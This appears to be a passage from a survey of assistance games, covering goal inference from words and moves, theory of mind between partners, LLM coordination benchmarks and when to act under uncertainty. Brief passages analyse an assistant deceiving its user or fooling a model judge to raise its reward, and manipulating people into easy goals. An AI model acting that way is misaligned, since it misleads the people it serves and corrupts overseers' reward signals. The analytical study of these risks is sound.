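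The reply is much weaker outside the special class of games. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what happens when one action is the best signal for several goals, which is unavoidable if there are more goals than actions. Their proof also excludes costly signals. And a game may allow several codes, as with the raised hands, where either signal could mean the tower and the other the bungalow. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the most obvious code, but there may be no obvious code for building a house with thousands of possible next blocks. In that case, a literal assistant that the human can correct over many moves looks like the safer default, and choosing a pragmatic one would require evidence that its users do teach.

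An assistant could also try to find out what kind of partner it has. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with spoken-style instructions for building with blocks. One simulated speaker left out a colour or number only when the context supplied it, and the other sometimes left it out when the context was misleading. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less confident with the misleading speaker, but they did not use this difference to decide when to ask questions, which carried a small penalty. GPT-5.1 asked almost none, and Gemini asked both speakers about 12 questions in 20 rounds. People who asked questions did so in 37.1% of rounds with the misleading speaker and 27.5% with the other.

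Pragmatic interpretation has worked better with words than with movements. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a pragmatic learner was significantly better than a literal one at using people's comments to learn what they wanted. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) reports a similar advantage on sentences written by people, mostly when those sentences were instructions. One likely reason is that a sentence is nearly always meant to inform someone, whereas a person who puts a block at the side may just be building.

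## Goals stated in words and goals that change during play

If a person asks an assistant "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are three red keys, the words alone don't specify which one to bring. People leave such details out because they expect the listener to see where they are heading. An assistant can use the same context if it treats both the person's words and their moves as evidence about the goal.

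### From a request to a key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant for the gem puzzles using CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a method that extends inverse planning to what people say as well as what they do.

CLIPS assumes that the human makes a *joint plan* for both players. For example, the assistant might fetch a red key while the human walks to the door it opens. The human carries out their half of the plan and expects the assistant to carry out the other. Their choices follow a Boltzmann model applied to pairs of moves. This avoids the circular reasoning of pedagogic humans and pragmatic assistants, because the human never considers how the assistant will interpret a move.

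Sometimes the human describes part of the plan aloud. CLIPS models this in three steps:

1. The human looks some moves ahead and picks out the important ones, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door.
2. They select one or more of these and form a command, such as "hand me key 2, which is red".
3. They put the command into everyday words.

For the last step, a language model that has seen a few examples estimates how likely the command is to produce the sentence that the assistant heard. The language model doesn't have to work out what the human wants. That comes from Bayes' rule:

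P(goal ∣ moves, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(moves ∣ joint plan for the goal) × P(words ∣ joint plan for the goal)

Suppose that three gems are equally likely. The human needs red key 2 for the yellow gem, red key 4 for the green one, and no red key for the blue one. Their opening moves have probability 0.6 under the plans for yellow and blue, and 0.1 under the plan for green. The request for a red key has probability 0.3 under the plans for yellow and green, and 0.01 under the plan for blue. The assistant's belief is then:

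| Gem | From the moves alone | From the words alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (red key 2) | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Green (red key 4) | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Blue (no red key) | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Neither source of evidence alone identifies the key, but together they clearly point to key 2. The assistant chooses the move with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over the three gems, and here it would normally fetch that key.

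The assistant has to ignore its own past moves when it infers the human's goal. If it has stood still so far and treats this inaction as part of the human's plan for both of them, it will conclude that the human wants a gem they can get without help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier models of cooperation could make this mistake.

### Comparison with human judgments

CLIPS can also fill in what a request omits. In one puzzle, the human asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem, and the assistant picks up both.

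The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each 15 of the 30 gem puzzles. Participants saw the human's moves and the instruction, marked the gems they thought likely, and chose how the assistant should help. The table compares the participants with CLIPS and several alternatives. The "literal" program looks for any action that satisfies the instruction and ignores the human's goal.

| | Probability given to the true gem | Share of the chosen help that was right | Length of the team's plan (CLIPS = 1) |
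|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Average participant | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal, most efficient action | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

CLIPS's goal estimates correlated at 0.93 with participants' average ratings, and its choices of help correlated at 0.96. The typical participant's correlations were 0.85 and 0.87, so CLIPS was closer to the group average than most participants were.

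Two of the low scores partly reflect the design of the test. The moves-only program barely beat random guessing among four gems, which would give the true one a probability of 0.25, but in some puzzles the human spoke before making any move, so it had no moves to use. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, received only the last frame of each animation and couldn't see which way the human had been walking, so its result is weak evidence about how current models would perform.

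No participant played with the assistant. The plan lengths come from a simulated human who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The study is therefore good evidence that CLIPS interprets requests as people do, but weaker evidence that it would save real players time.

Its language probabilities may also be fragile. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that such probabilities often change with typos and text length. That study's assistant instead asks a language model to rate in words how well each possible intent fits the conversation.

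### Deciding what to tell a partner

CLIPS understands requests but never speaks. An assistant that can talk could also help by passing on information, if each player sees only part of the house. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, proposed a rule for choosing what to say. The assistant imagines the human's plan with and without a fact, and calculates

value of telling = D(plan with the fact ‖ plan without it) − cost of a message

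D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a person who needs a plate will look in the fridge with probability 0.9 and on the coffee table with probability 0.1. Once they hear that the plates are on the coffee table, the two probabilities swap. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Telling them where the apples are changes neither probability, so the divergence is zero and the penalty for sending a message makes its value negative. For questions, the assistant does the same calculation with its own plan. It sends the message with the highest value, or stays silent if every value is negative.

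The rule measures how much a plan changes, not necessarily how much it improves. If the person already knows where some plates are, hearing about others one step closer could reverse their plan but save only one step. Ying and colleagues use the divergence because it is hard to estimate directly how a message affects the final result.

They first tested the rule with simulated humans, in a version of Overcooked with two separate rooms where hot food gradually cooled. They added up steps, messages and penalties for cold food, so a lower total was better. The total was 58 with the new rule and 65 with a silent assistant. An assistant that talked on a fixed schedule, announcing every finished step and regularly asking about the human's progress, did worse than the silent one, with a total of 72.

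Twelve people then did household chores in VirtualHome, each doing one alone and one with each of four assistants. The assistant that used the rule saved them the most steps. Another assistant mentioned random objects that the person hadn't seen. It had done slightly better than a silent assistant with simulated humans, because it occasionally said something useful, but it did no better with real people, because they stopped paying attention to it.

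Participants also felt that only the assistant with the new rule understood their goal. One of the other assistants, built on a language model, inferred goals by the same method but talked only about its own part of the chore, so people couldn't tell that it had understood theirs. Each person did only one chore with each assistant, so the study is too small to show how large the benefits are.

### Goals that aren't on a list

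In all these games, the researchers listed the possible goals in advance, and the goal stayed the same during play. But someone shopping for a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "a vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" only when asked. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *open-universe assistance game* for such cases. Such a game replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink and change during play. The reward is the number of current goals the players have satisfied.

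An assistant that maximised this reward could gain by talking people into many small, easy goals. The problem doesn't arise in a game with a fixed θ, because the assistant can't change what counts as success. Ma and colleagues avoid it in practice because their method, GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), doesn't try to maximise the reward directly. They consider exact solutions infeasible and don't claim that GOOD is optimal.

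GOOD uses a language model for each of its steps:

- **Proposing.** After a round of conversation, the model writes a few alternative lists of what the person might want. These can include things the person hasn't mentioned.
- **Pruning.** The model removes lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive.
- **Ranking.** The model sees pairs of lists and says which better represents what the person wants.
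- **Acting.** The model chooses an action that serves the lists with high enough scores, or asks about the others.

In the ranking step, a list gets two points for a win and two points against it for a loss. If both lists seem equally likely, each gets a point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a point against it. GOOD uses these totals to define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Its average is

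score = (points for + 1) / (points for + points against + 2)

GOOD acts on a list if this score is at least 0.85 and the variance of the distribution is at most 0.02. A list with three wins and no losses scores 7/8, or 0.875, and passes. A list with one loss needs eight wins to pass. The designers meant the variance limit to stop GOOD from acting on too few comparisons, but any list that scores 0.85 or more already has a variance below 0.017, so the limit has no effect unless the user makes it stricter.

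The score estimates how often a list beats the others, which may all be wrong, so it isn't the probability that the list is right. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When the candidates were rephrasings of the five options, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time, while asking a model directly for the best candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. The method's success therefore depends mainly on whether the right goal is among the proposals.

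### Simulated shoppers and model judges

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of coding task. In each, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed an assistant that reread the whole conversation, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The differences were larger for the robot and the coding tasks than for shopping, where many baskets were acceptable. But the researchers tried seven versions of GOOD and only one of each alternative, so comparing the best version with the alternatives favours GOOD.

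The users were also simulated. GPT-4o-mini played each one from a written profile, such as a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake, and was told not to reveal these preferences too quickly. Because the profiles stayed fixed, the experiments tested whether GOOD could keep up with preferences that came out gradually, but not whether it could follow a person who changed their mind.

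Language models scored the results as well. To check them, the researchers had people rate some of the same shopping baskets and robot actions:

| Percentage score | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping: rereading the conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Shopping: GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| Shopping: GOOD with one direct choice | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Robot: rereading the conversation | 43.8 | 29.1 |
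| Robot: GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| Robot: GOOD with one direct choice | 61.9 | 48.1 |

Human raters and the model judge both rated the two versions of GOOD above rereading the conversation. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot, but these figures can be reproduced from just three pairs of averages per task, and three points can easily line up by chance. For the robot, the model judge's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while the human scores differed by less than two. In both tasks, the human raters and the model judge also disagreed about which version held the better conversations. The judge seems good enough to detect a large difference between methods but not to choose between similar ones. The human raters only read the results and never used the assistant.

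### Goals the human has yet to discover

In the 2019 assistive bandit, the person is still learning what they like. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) had already described a game of this kind, in which neither player knows the reward parameter θ and only the human experiences the reward.

In Chan's example, a person has one cup of tea or coffee every morning. They like only one of the two but haven't tried either. They gain 1 point for drinking the one they like and lose 0.1 points for making a drink. The assistant can make one before they wake up, but it never learns how much they enjoyed it.

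If the person knew their taste, the assistant should wait a day, see what they make, and then make the same drink every morning. With a person who doesn't know, this is a disaster. They choose at random on the first day, and the assistant then serves that drink forever, which is the wrong one half the time. The assistant should instead make either drink on the first day so that the person can find out what they like. On the second day it should let them choose, and from the third it can copy their choice. Over 15 days, the expected totals are:

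| Assistant's policy | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Copy the person's first choice | 7.4 |
| Never help | 13.0 |
| Let the person taste, then choose, then copy | 14.4 |

The assistant that assumes people know what they want does much worse than no assistant. The best policy also depends on how the person learns. Chan considers someone choosing between two drinks who is so pessimistic about untried ones that they stick with the first they taste. The assistant should serve that person both drinks before letting them choose.

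This makes the game much harder to solve. The human now has private experiences, so the assistant has to track what the human has come to believe as well as its own belief about the goal. Chan showed that the assistant's problem is still a POMDP if the human follows a known rule with limited memory, but the hidden state must then include that memory.

Chan also trained assistants for a larger version, with four slot machines, unknown chances of winning and 15 rounds. How much they helped depended on how the simulated human played. One human stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss. This human averaged 8.48 wins alone and 9.94 with help, because the assistant could infer from each switch that the last pull had lost. The best possible average was 10.25, and humans who already played close to it gained little or nothing.

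An assistant trained for one kind of human sometimes made another kind do worse. Of the 16 mismatched pairs Chan tried, seven did better than the human alone, seven did worse and two did the same. The losses were mostly small, but they mean that an assistant for undecided people needs a good model of how those people learn as well as what they might like.

### Training language models in assistance games

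GOOD and CLIPS use language models as they are. Laidlaw and colleagues ended their 2025 paper on the house-building game with a proposal to train language models on assistance games directly:

| Part of the game | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| Actions | The messages of the user and the assistant |
| State | All messages so far |
| θ | A written description of a task, hidden from the assistant |
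| Human model | A language model that knows the task and plays the user |
| Reward | A second language model's verdict on whether the assistant completed the task |

Laidlaw and colleagues expect two benefits over standard training on human ratings. Since the reward depends on the whole conversation, the assistant has a reason to ask what the user means when the first message is unclear. It also has less reason to deceive the user, because doing so doesn't fool a judge that has the task description. In a programming task scored by tests, some hidden from the user, the assistant is rewarded for fixing bugs the user would never have noticed. The second argument assumes that the assistant can't learn to fool the judge instead. Hidden tests protect against this better than a language model's judgment, but only for tasks that people can test this way.

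Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an experiment close to the proposal. A language model summarised what users had wanted in real conversations with chatbots. A simulated user then pursued each of these aims for up to five turns with a small assistant that saw only the messages. Two other language models that knew the aim scored each conversation, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to raise the score.

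The assistant's improvement depended on which simulated user it trained with. When that user was a language model given only instructions for the role, the assistant's average score with it rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people chose between two assistants' replies during a writing task, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. For an assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58.1%.

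This supports the idea that hidden-goal training can work, but it doesn't settle the proposal's main claims. The participants compared replies as they arrived, much as human raters do in standard training, so the study doesn't show whether the assistant was more honest or better at finding out what people wanted. The judges also didn't run hidden tests on code. On a separate benchmark of real requests, training with the better simulated user made answers clearer and more specific but didn't significantly improve code correctness.

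*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports that training with simulated users helped. Every trained version of a small assistant satisfied more items on the benchmark's checklists than the untrained model. In some versions, the simulated user supplied the reward instead of a separate judge. This is simpler, but it weakens the protection against deception that Laidlaw and colleagues intended, because an assistant can earn a higher reward by fooling the user.

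This training takes many conversations, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that generating them and updating a large model are expensive. The alternative is to reason about the game during the conversation. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* keeps a small set of possible intents and updates it after each message, without any training. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, when its prompt included examples of other users, and 50% to 52% without examples. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44%. The users were also simulated, and the assistant had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not learn from a user's reaction to a half-finished dish.

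## When both partners must model each other

A person working with an assistant has to guess what it will do next, just as the assistant has to guess what the person wants. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fire that a person and an assistant can put out only with both a hydrant and an extinguisher. They can't talk, but each can see where the other is going. The person is closer to the hydrant than to the extinguisher. If the assistant expects the person to take the hydrant whatever it does, it makes the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person watches the assistant and adapts, the assistant can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is faster for the team.

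When the assistant also has private information, each partner has to guess the other's. In La Boca, for example, the human and the robot each have to work out the other's picture of the finished structure.

### I think that you think

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) describes a word game for language models in which the right answer depends on what one player knows about the other. A tailor and a surgeon have to pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without talking. If each knows the other's trade, the obvious choice is "stitches", which fits both. In another version, the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's trade but knows that the tailor knows the surgeon's. The surgeon's best choice is now "scalpel", and a tailor who follows this reasoning should pick "scalpel" too. The tailor knows as much about the surgeon's trade as before but needs a different answer because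 the surgeon knows less.

Such reasoning can go on forever. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, simulated two agents that start in opposite corners of a 3×3 grid and want to swap places. The shortest route for both goes through the centre, and if they meet there, they stay stuck. Suppose the agents are A and B:

- If A expects B to take the centre, A should go around.
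- If A thinks that B expects A to take the centre, then B will go around, and A should take the centre.
- If A thinks that B has already worked this out, then B will take the centre, and A should go around.

In the simulation, two agents collided when neither predicted the other's route. When one predicted that the other would take the shortest route, it went around and both arrived. If both had predicted this, both would have taken the detour, although only one needed to. Each further step of reasoning about the partner reverses the choice again, and there is no natural place to stop.

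Most methods stop at a fixed depth. A *level-0* player ignores its partner, a *level-1* player chooses the best response to a level-0 partner, and so on, in the same kind of progression that leads from the lone human to the pragmatic assistant. Alternatively, a player can work out the best plan for the whole team, do its own part and expect its partner to do the rest. This avoids the regress, but it fails if the players settle on different plans. In the grid, the team does equally well whichever agent takes the detour, so looking for the best plan doesn't determine which agent should take it.

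### Dividing the work without talking

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches in a method called Bayesian Delegation. They tested it in kitchens inspired by Overcooked, where all the cooks know the recipe but can't discuss who does what. A cook therefore has to infer which sub-task each of the others is working on, such as chopping the tomato or fetching a plate.

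Each cook keeps a belief over *allocations*, which are complete assignments of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks, this belief is

P(allocation ∣ moves) ∝ P(allocation) × P(left cook's moves ∣ its sub-task) × P(right cook's moves ∣ its sub-task)

The starting probabilities favour allocations that the team can finish quickly, and the other terms come from a Boltzmann model. Suppose the remaining sub-tasks are chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce. The two ways of splitting them start at 0.3 each, and the two ways of working together on one of them start at 0.2 each. The right cook then makes a move that has probability 0.8 if it is after the tomato and 0.2 if it is after the lettuce, while the left cook's move fits both equally well. The belief becomes:

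| Left cook | Right cook | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Tomato | Tomato | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The left cook acts on the most probable allocation and goes for the lettuce.

Each cook calculates this belief as an onlooker would, ignoring its private intentions and treating its own moves as evidence, just like its partner's. Since both cooks have seen the same moves, their beliefs tend to converge, and neither has to work out what the other thinks of it.

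The method must still choose each cook's moves. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, each uses level-1 reasoning. It predicts its partner's path as if the partner treated everyone else as standing still, then plans around that path. If they share a sub-task, each cook imagines a single planner controlling both of them, then carries out its own half of the plan. Cooks on opposite sides of a counter can thus discover that one should pass the tomato to the other, although nobody programmed them to pass things.

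Wang and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Every team consisted of identical cooks and had at most 100 steps.

| Type of cook | Steps with two cooks | Steps with three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Never updates its starting belief | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
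| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Takes its own quickest sub-task and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, starting with a sensible guess about who was best placed for each job saved 15 steps, while watching the partner saved only about two. Inference mattered more with three cooks and for a salad that the cooks could assemble in several orders. When making that salad, cooks that never updated their beliefs often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other a lettuce, with neither putting its item down for the other.

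The advantage was also smaller with unfamiliar partners. When Wang and colleagues paired each type of cook with the other types, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps on average and the version that started with equal probabilities took 48.8, a difference well within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, forty-five people watched six scenes and judged what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their average judgments better than the alternatives did, though none of these people cooked with it.

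*Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) tested a simpler agent with people in a cooking game. Of the 111 participants, 55 played with an agent and the rest played with each other. The agent inferred its partner's sub-task from the partner's latest move. If both were pursuing the same sub-task and the partner was closer, the agent left it to the partner. The agent did not model how other players reasoned about it.

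Teams of a person and this agent scored about 122 points more per map than teams with an agent that ignored its partner's intentions. That is a little less than the 150 points that a single dish could earn at most. The benefit was largest on maps where the tasks were far apart or the route between them was long, since two cooks going for the same onion waste more time there. Pairs of people still scored highest. Lim and colleagues noticed that some of these pairs had learned to pass chopped onions across the board, which none of the agents could have learned.

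### What people think the assistant is doing

These agents infer what their partner is trying to do, but they don't consider how their own moves look to that partner. Yu and colleagues built an assistant that does. In their main game, played on an 8×8 grid, the human and the assistant each have their own star and triangle to walk to. They score if they reach matching shapes without colliding. In the final experiment, nobody told the human which shape to choose, so the partners had to settle on one as they walked.

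The researchers first had 190 people play towards assigned shapes and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network predicted 79% of the moves of people who were not in its training data. A model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 45%, although in some of its errors the person may have taken a different path of the same length, since a grid often has several equally short paths. The network serves as a level-0 human, who walks to a goal and ignores the assistant.

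The level-1 human infers the assistant's goal from its moves, which is inverse planning with the roles reversed. Taking the move probabilities from the network assumes that people interpret the assistant as if it walked like a person.

A second experiment tested how well people read such moves. Three hundred participants watched four to eight moves and guessed where each player was heading. When the players took the shortest path or imitated people, participants were right only 55% to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing at random between two shapes. Yu and colleagues then trained players with a bonus for moves that would help a simulated observer guess correctly. People understood these players much better, especially when the simulated observer expected humanlike moves rather than perfect ones.

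In the final experiment, 400 people played 30 games each with one of five assistants. Teams did best with the assistant trained with the level-1 human. It did significantly better than the assistant trained with the level-0 human (p < 0.0001), and also beat two assistants trained with varied populations of artificial partners. The assistant trained only with copies of itself did worst.

This result may seem surprising, given how badly people guessed in the second experiment. A likely explanation is that the assistant learned to show where it was going, because its simulated partner could respond only to moves the partner could interpret.

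Simulations show what happens if the assistant is wrong about its partner:

| Simulated human | Assistant trained with level-0 human | Assistant trained with level-1 human |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant (level 0) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the assistant's goal (level 1) | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The assistant trained with the level-1 human expects to be watched, which gains 0.11 if the human is watching and loses about 0.06 if not. By these figures, it is the better choice if more than about a third of people pay attention to what it is doing. The threshold would differ in other games. In this one, both partners know exactly how the scoring works and have to infer only what the other intends to do.

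### Two private pictures

In La Boca, the scoring depends on information that neither player has in full. After each human turn, the robot that Mangalindan and colleagues built should ideally use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the human's picture, based on both what the human did and what they said. This requires a model of how people build. A Boltzmann model would have to solve a separate planning problem for every candidate picture, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, instead. It receives a candidate picture and the current structure as seen from the human's side, and predicts what a person with that picture would plausibly do. A further step compares these predictions with what the human actually did, and assigns a higher probability to pictures whose predictions match better.

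The language model also plans the robot's moves, first choosing an intermediate aim and then a particular piece and position. Before the robot acts, an ordinary program checks that the piece is still available, stays within the grid, doesn't overlap another piece and has support from below. If a move breaks a rule, the program reports which one, and the language model tries again. The robot can still make a bad move, because the program checks only whether the move is possible.

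In the experiment, five graduate students each played with the full system, with a version that did not model the human's understanding, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. Their average trust rating was 68.6 before they started.

| Robot | Average steps | Average trust rating afterwards | Participants who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.2 | 84.9 | 5 of 5 |
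| Without the belief | 6.4 | 81.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 | 1 of 5 |

Four participants gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its figure of 10.2 steps does not measure completion time. A structure needs nine pieces and a player places one per turn, so a "step" presumably covers a turn by each player. The minimum would then be five steps, and the full system came very close to that.

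The belief saved about one step, too small a difference to be conclusive with five people. The robot had only four candidate pictures and updated its belief just twice per game. Participants could also tell the robot what they wanted, whether or not it used the belief. The reinforcement-learning policy did far worse, but it received no speech as input, so its failure can't be attributed to poor inference alone.

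Simulated games give a different ranking. Two reinforcement-learning policies playing together completed all ten of their games, in five steps on average. Two language-model planners completed 60% and needed 12 steps, and mixed pairs completed none within the 15-step limit. The reinforcement-learning policies had evidently adapted to each other in ways no other partner could follow. The language-model planners did much worse with each other than with people, which suggests that the human participants did much of the coordinating.

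The robot's belief is also incomplete because it represents what the human might believe, but not what the human has inferred about the robot's beliefs.

### Language models as partners

The La Boca software told the language model when to consider the human's picture. Earlier research had tested how well language models understand their partners with less guidance. For *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 situations from four cooperative games, including Overcooked and Hanabi. For each situation, they asked about the state of the game, what the partner intended or needed, and the best next move. The models did best on the state of the game, worse on the partner, and worst on the next move, where some scored below random guessing.

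GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model tested, showed a similar pattern in play. In Overcooked, a cook can often decide what to do by looking at the pots and where everyone is, and GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained by self-play in three of five kitchens. The models struggled in Hanabi, which depends much more on what the partner knows. In an escape game, asking GPT-4-turbo to interpret its partner's situation before moving raised its success rate from 50% to 83%, but over very few trials.

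Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 newer models on Hanabi. Even in the simplest version, they had to tell the models what each player already knew about their own cards, because otherwise the models gave clues their partners didn't need. The best models averaged 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialised programs playing with copies of themselves.

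Four of the strongest models then had to track for themselves what each player knew, using notes from their previous turn. Scores fell by 1.2 points for o3, about 2.1 for Grok 3 Mini, and about 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These losses may reflect errors in keeping track of information as much as a poor understanding of other players.

Two other results were more encouraging. Replacing one o4-mini player with the stronger Grok 3 Mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points, so the two models' playing styles were at least compatible. Training a small model on moves that another language model had rated raised the small model's score from about 5 to about 12. The trained model also won about 72% of the time, up from 61%, in a game where ten players must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target without seeing one another's guesses.

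A model may predict its partner correctly and still not act on the prediction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two players preferred different options but scored only if they chose the same one. People usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when it had to predict the other player's move before making its own. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem, since the book also reports theory-of-mind tests in which accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer.

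Models from late 2025 could still fail at very simple games. In one game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gets 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. The players have never agreed on what the light means, so if Bob guesses its meaning at random, the team scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points on average. Showing him the animal guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. The light is better only if Bob will interpret it correctly more than 75% of the time.

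As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that there was no real reason to prefer either meaning, but decided that "on" would naturally mean "cat". As Bob, GPT-5.2 found it just as natural that "on" meant "dog". Telling models that they were playing with a copy of themselves made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 showed the animal more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Giving the models a shared set of written principles for coordination led them to consistently choose the safe 5 points.

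Sharing private views also remained difficult for small models. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) used a version of the Lego puzzle in which language models played both the builder and the three directors. A builder that saw all three views almost completed every structure. When it had to rely on the directors, the team got only 10% to 16% beyond the starting position in 20 turns. The builder with full information also chose from three legal moves based on the true goal, so the comparison may exaggerate how much was lost in communication.

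Newer models have improved results most where they can prepare before the game. The coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested do this by trying out and revising their programs. In one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens that require a signalling system, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions scored 218 points together, compared with 23 for the best earlier method. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game with cards, programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.5 and 6.9 points in a version with imperfect memory. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

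More capable models wrote better programs, but being able to test and revise them probably mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which often relied on an arbitrary signal in the cat-and-dog game, was one of the coding agents that did well in OvercookedV2, though the games are too different for a clean comparison.

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written description of conventions that human players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs played better than earlier methods. When paired with copies of themselves, they scored lower than the best specialised programs. The researchers then used the programs to guide reinforcement learning, which produced the best results both with this bot and with bots trained on records of human games. The study didn't test the programs with people, and the bots trained on human games were its closest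 substitute for human partners.

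## Choosing helpful actions while the goal is uncertain

An assistant with a good idea of what its partner wants still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose the assistant in the house-building game can place one of two blocks, and only one belongs in the plan. Placing the right block scores 1 point, and placing the wrong one loses 1. If the assistant waits a turn, the human's next move will make the goal clear, but the team loses 0.3 points for the delay.

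If a correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, an assistant that is 60% confident about the goal earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average by acting now. If waiting reveals the goal but loses 0.3 points, the assistant earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by waiting. With confidence p, acting now earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 0.7 only if p is above 0.85. If waiting loses c points, the threshold is 1 − c/2, so the assistant needs less certainty to act when waiting loses more points.

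### Waiting, hedging and safe help

The threshold also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. In the Minecraft game, breaking a wrong block restores the lost point, so fixing a mistake takes only two extra turns, one to break the block and one to place the right one. At 0.3 points per turn, a wrong guess still ends with 0.4 points. Acting at 60% confidence is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, slightly more than waiting, and the threshold falls from 85% to 50%. This assumes that somebody notices the mistake at once. In their *MindZero* experiments, Zhang and colleagues point out that an assistant can lose a lot of time working towards the wrong goal before revising its guess.

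Waiting is less attractive if the evidence comes slowly. Suppose each turn has only a one-in-four chance of making the goal clear. The assistant then waits four turns on average and loses 1.2 points, so waiting is worth −0.2. Guessing at 60% confidence is better, even if mistakes are final.

Many assistants can't make this comparison because they use a shortcut. Like the dog in the ghost hunt, they average the value of each move over the possible goals, as if all uncertainty would disappear after the current turn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this as an optimistic approximation, although it is exact in the special games the paper studies. In the slow example, an assistant using the shortcut would value waiting at 0.7 every turn and keep waiting. It also has no reason to act to reveal the goal sooner, because it expects to learn the goal anyway. The shortcut is popular because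 it takes little computation and still lets an assistant help at low confidence. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* attributes both advantages to hindsight optimization, a robotics method of this kind.

If both plans include the same foundation block, placing it scores 1 point at any level of confidence, and waiting would only waste time.

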